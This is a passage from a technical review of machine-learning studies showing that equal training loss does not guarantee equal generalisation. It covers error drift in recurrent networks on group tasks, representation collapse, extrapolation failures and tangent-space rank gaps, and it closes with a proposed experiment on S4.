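### Errors that grow with sequence length

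A recurrent network faces the same difficulty when it updates its state after every input. Eight of the two-layer affine designs that Chung and colleagues tested on S3 completed the training, which ended at length 60. The longest sequences on which they stayed at least 90% accurate differed widely:

- Mamba-3 reached 60 elements.
- Simple AUSSM reached 100.
- Negative Mamba and four designs based on a rule for overwriting stored associations reached 200.
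- A recurrent network with gates that depend only on the input reached 1,000, the longest length tested.

These are the best runs of each design, and Chung and colleagues did not match them for training loss. The runs show only that networks passing the same training stage can fail at very different lengths.

Affine networks cannot remove errors along the directions that separate the states. A trained network also adds a small error η each time a loop of inputs brings every group element back to itself, so after t loops

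error(t) = error(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + η_(t−1).

If the new errors tend to point the same way, their sum grows in proportion to t. Chung and colleagues compare this growth with the room available. They divide the average distance between a state and the centre of its class by the smallest distance between two centres. Below a ratio of ½, a state at the average distance is still closer to its own centre than to any other. A network with a steady drift therefore crosses the threshold after roughly

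½ × (distance between centres) / (drift per loop).

Among the S3 runs that passed length 60 and later crossed the threshold, the time of crossing predicted the longest sequence a network could handle well, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The networks failed somewhat later than the threshold suggests, at a median ratio of 0.97. Training loss at length 60 is little help in predicting when a network will fail. Two networks with ratios of 0.05 and 0.3 at that length may both choose the right element almost every time, although the second has used up much more of its margin.

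Chung and colleagues also added random noise to the state at step 20 and tracked the error. In networks whose update depends on the current state, such as the tanh RNN, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. In the input-gated network that reached length 1,000, the error grew. That network kept working because the distances between its classes also grew, so good performance at 1,000 elements does not prove that a network corrects its errors.

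Generalisation also depends on the group. Parity has only two states, so an affine network can swap them by reflecting everything about their midpoint. An error then changes sign at each swap but does not grow. Seven of the eleven one-layer affine designs tracked parity up to length 1,000, but none of them tracked S3 that far.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general bound for any chain of approximate steps. Suppose step k adds an error of at most ε_k, and each later step j stretches distances by a factor of at most L_j. The final error is then at most each ε_k multiplied by all the later factors, summed over k. With an error of 0.0001 at each of 20 steps, the bound is 0.002 if every factor is 1, but over 100 if every step doubles distances. Rotations have a factor of exactly 1, so the bound is just the sum of the individual errors. A network that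 pulls each state back towards the centre of its class has a factor below 1 near that centre, and its errors stay bounded.

### Perfect loss with a collapsed representation

In both settings, the tests go beyond the trained depth or length. Loss can also mislead on familiar inputs if the aim is to learn something that the loss does not measure directly.

In *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, Hong (2026) trained small transformers on images. Each network splits an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called an embedding, and predicts the next patch's embedding from the earlier ones. The loss is the negative cosine between prediction and target, so its minimum is −1. A network can reach −1 by giving every patch the same embedding, which makes prediction trivial but destroys all information about the image.

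A common safeguard, called stop-gradient, treats the target embedding as fixed when computing each update, so the network has to move its prediction towards the target. This makes training less likely to end with identical embeddings, but it does not change the value of the loss, so identical embeddings still score −1.

Hong compared the full method with a version without stop-gradient and a version that predicts the current patch, which the network can copy. He measured what the networks had learned by training a linear classifier, or probe, to predict an image's label from their internal states. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). The effective rank is for the patch embeddings, and the accuracy is for the best layer.

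| Dataset | Version | Loss | Effective rank | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | full method | −0.926 | 17.1 | 87.3% |
| MNIST | no stop-gradient | −1.000 | 4.0 | 60.0% |
| MNIST | predicts the current patch | −1.000 | 14.6 | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | full method | −0.958 | 21.0 | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | no stop-gradient | −1.000 | 2.1 | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | predicts the current patch | −1.000 | 18.1 | 31.2% |

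On MNIST, both versions with a perfect loss learned much less useful representations than the full method. The version without stop-gradient is the fairer comparison because it has the same loss function as the full method. The version that predicts the current patch has an easier task, so its loss of −1 is not comparable.

Effective rank did not order the networks by probe accuracy either. The MNIST network with the lowest probe accuracy had only learned to copy, yet its effective rank was 14.6, far above the 4.0 of the network that scored 60.0%. Effective rank did detect the collapse caused by removing stop-gradient, but it did not detect this copying.

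On CIFAR-10, networks with perfect loss did not score worse at their best layer. This may reflect the test more than the networks. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scores 32.1%, so none of the networks had learned much that helps with these labels, and a collapsed network had little to lose. At the final layer, the copying version did score lower, with 22.4% compared with 28.2% for the full method. Hong trained each version only once, for eight passes through MNIST and sixteen through CIFAR-10, so the results indicate what can happen but not how often.

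A network trained on text can also reach a low loss by moving its representations of different words closer together. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) studies networks that predict the internal representation of missing words instead of the words themselves. Several words may fit a gap. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of their representations, and the remaining loss is the variance around that average. Suppose two words are equally likely and their representations are a distance of 2 apart. The best prediction is the midpoint, with a squared error of 1. If the network moves the two representations ten times closer together, the error falls to 0.01, but the network predicts the word no better and the two words are harder to tell apart.

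Dinh and Vo trained a text network of this kind and a matching image network on 100,000 examples each. The text network transferred poorly to other tasks as its effective rank fell and its representations became more similar, and they saw the same pattern with five samples of text. However, they chose a learning-rate schedule that slowed the collapse enough to observe it, and the gap between training and validation loss became unstable. Their experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but they did not compare networks at equal loss.

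### A closer fit without matching extrapolation

Networks can also reach a lower training loss without a comparable improvement outside the training region. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested them between 2.2 and 4 units. They compared ReLU networks, which fit a function with flat pieces, with networks built from sine waves, which suit this target better.

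| Network | Training loss | Error at unseen distances |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.33 |
| Sine | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 to 1.31 |

The sine networks fitted the training data 6 to 116 times better, but their error at unseen distances was only about half as large. That error was still large. The target lies between −1 and 1, so a network that always output zero would have had an error of at most 1. The sine network with the best fit was also one of the worst sine networks at extrapolating.

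The data were only part of the obstacle, because a search over formulas, also run by Rocha and colleagues, found sin(x² + y²) itself from the same training points. The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so anyone who knows the formula can find the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points within the training region. The formula's error on the distant points was about 10⁻¹⁶. The search had an important advantage, since its building blocks included the sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula, but the poor fit to the training data made the failure visible.

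Another network received only the distance from the origin, so it treated all angles alike by design. For a target that depends only on distance, its error was about the same at unseen angles (0.046) as in the training region (0.049). The built-in symmetry did not guarantee correct behaviour at unseen distances, where the error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of an ordinary network.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only when its internal computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. These experiments are not enough to support that claim, and an approximate model can be good enough over a limited range, as the recurrent networks on S3 were. But the sine networks show that training loss can improve a great deal without the network learning the rule. The experiments do not show that rank was responsible, because Rocha and colleagues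 compared kinds of network, not the ranks of their states.

### Parameters that training never changes

Training can also leave part of a network untouched. When gradient descent reduces the error on a training input xₙ, it changes the output at another input x by an amount proportional to the inner product

∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x would change with each parameter. If the gradient at a test input contains a direction that is perpendicular to the gradients at all the training inputs, no training example can correct the output along that direction. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, detect this by comparing two ranks. One is the rank of the matrix of gradients at the training inputs, and the other is its rank after adding the gradients at the test inputs. They call an increase a tangent-space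 rank gap.

Their example is a network with six ReLU units that learns the line y = 2x + 1 from 100 points between 0 and 1.98. Each unit outputs zero until x exceeds its threshold. When all six thresholds started at 1, every unit was active on some of the training data, the two ranks stayed equal and the test loss fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, that unit was active only on test inputs above 2, so its parameters never changed during training. The gap between the two ranks persisted, and the test loss stayed higher than when all six thresholds started at 1.

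Varying the silent unit's output weight, a, gives networks with exactly equal training loss. Beyond its threshold, the unit adds a(x − 2) to the output. Changing a from 0 to 5 therefore raises the output at x = 3 by 5 but leaves every training output the same, so the training loss cannot be used to tell which value of a is better.

Guo and colleagues also prove that, once training has settled, the remaining error lies almost entirely in directions that the gradients do not cover. The proof assumes squared error, a very small learning rate and a smooth network, so it does not apply to their ReLU example. Rank in this result means the number of directions in which inputs can change the parameters, not the rank of a state, and a network could have a full-rank state and still have a tangent-space gap. The two ranks could be related in a group task if some elements never occurred in training,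 but they did not study groups.

### Earlier comparisons at the same loss

Two papers from 2022 made the general point that equal training loss does not guarantee equal generalisation, before anyone studied it in terms of state rank. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, by Liu, Ash and colleagues, studies machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state. It proves that a transformer can reproduce the machine's states with far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols, for example by combining neighbouring stretches in pairs. The trained transformers found such shortcuts, which were accurate on familiar sequences but brittle when the sequences changed.

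Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared language models with the same pretraining loss. They trained models on simplified datasets to the lowest loss that the data allow, and found that the models still differed in how well they performed on other tasks. They produced these differences by continuing to train after the loss had converged, by using larger models and by changing the training algorithm. Among models with the same loss, the flatness of the loss around the solution predicted which would transfer better. Flatness here means how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, and it is not a measure of rank.

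Later work on state tracking supports the same conclusion, though the comparisons are looser. Chung and colleagues cite two examples. In 2025, Terzic and colleagues reported that some simplified recurrent networks fit automata at the training lengths but fail on longer sequences. In 2026, Shakerinava and colleagues found that two-layer networks with enough capacity for S3 did not learn solutions that work beyond the training length. Larson's ProsQA networks differed widely in rank at similar accuracy, but they may not have used the state at all.

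### An experiment at matched loss

None of these studies compares networks that were trained on the same group task to exactly the same loss but have states of different rank. No such experiment is known, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a new field.

Larson's group networks cannot be used to test whether equal training loss means equal generalisation, because the cosine ceiling keeps the loss of a rank-2 state for S4 above 0.18. A rank-3 network would match that loss only if its training were stopped early, and any difference in generalisation could then come from the unfinished training.

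A fair experiment needs a task on which a low-rank solution can reach the same loss. One option is to train a recurrent network with a non-linear update and a learned output layer to predict the running product in S4, using cross-entropy loss. In principle, such a network could represent the 24 elements as distinct points in a plane, using only two directions even though d_min is 3. The experimenter would project the state onto two, three or four directions after every step in some networks and leave it unrestricted in others.

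Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks on cyclic groups of order 2 to 22, stopping each one when its loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps. They varied the group, the sequence length and the width of the hidden layer, but not the rank of a state. A similar rule could match losses for S4 by stopping every network at the same low loss, measured on one fixed set of sequences. The losses should also match at each position in the sequence, since equal averages could hide a network that does well early and poorly later. The results should include networks that never reach the chosen loss, because leaving them out would hide how hard it is to train at low rank.

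The tests would then cover new sequences of the training length, sequences of up to 1,000 elements, and sequences that continue from a slightly disturbed state. Each setting would need many random seeds, since a single run could not separate the effect of rank from chance.

The two-direction networks might generalise worse because 24 points are more crowded in a plane than in three dimensions. Comparing networks by Chung and colleagues' ratio of spread to separation could test this explanation. If networks with the same ratio last equally long whatever their rank, rank matters mainly because it affects how much room the states have. If the two-direction networks still fail sooner at the same ratio, the missing direction also harms generalisation in some other way. If they match the others on every test, a network whose state has fewer than d_min directions can generalise as well as one with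 enough, at least on this task.
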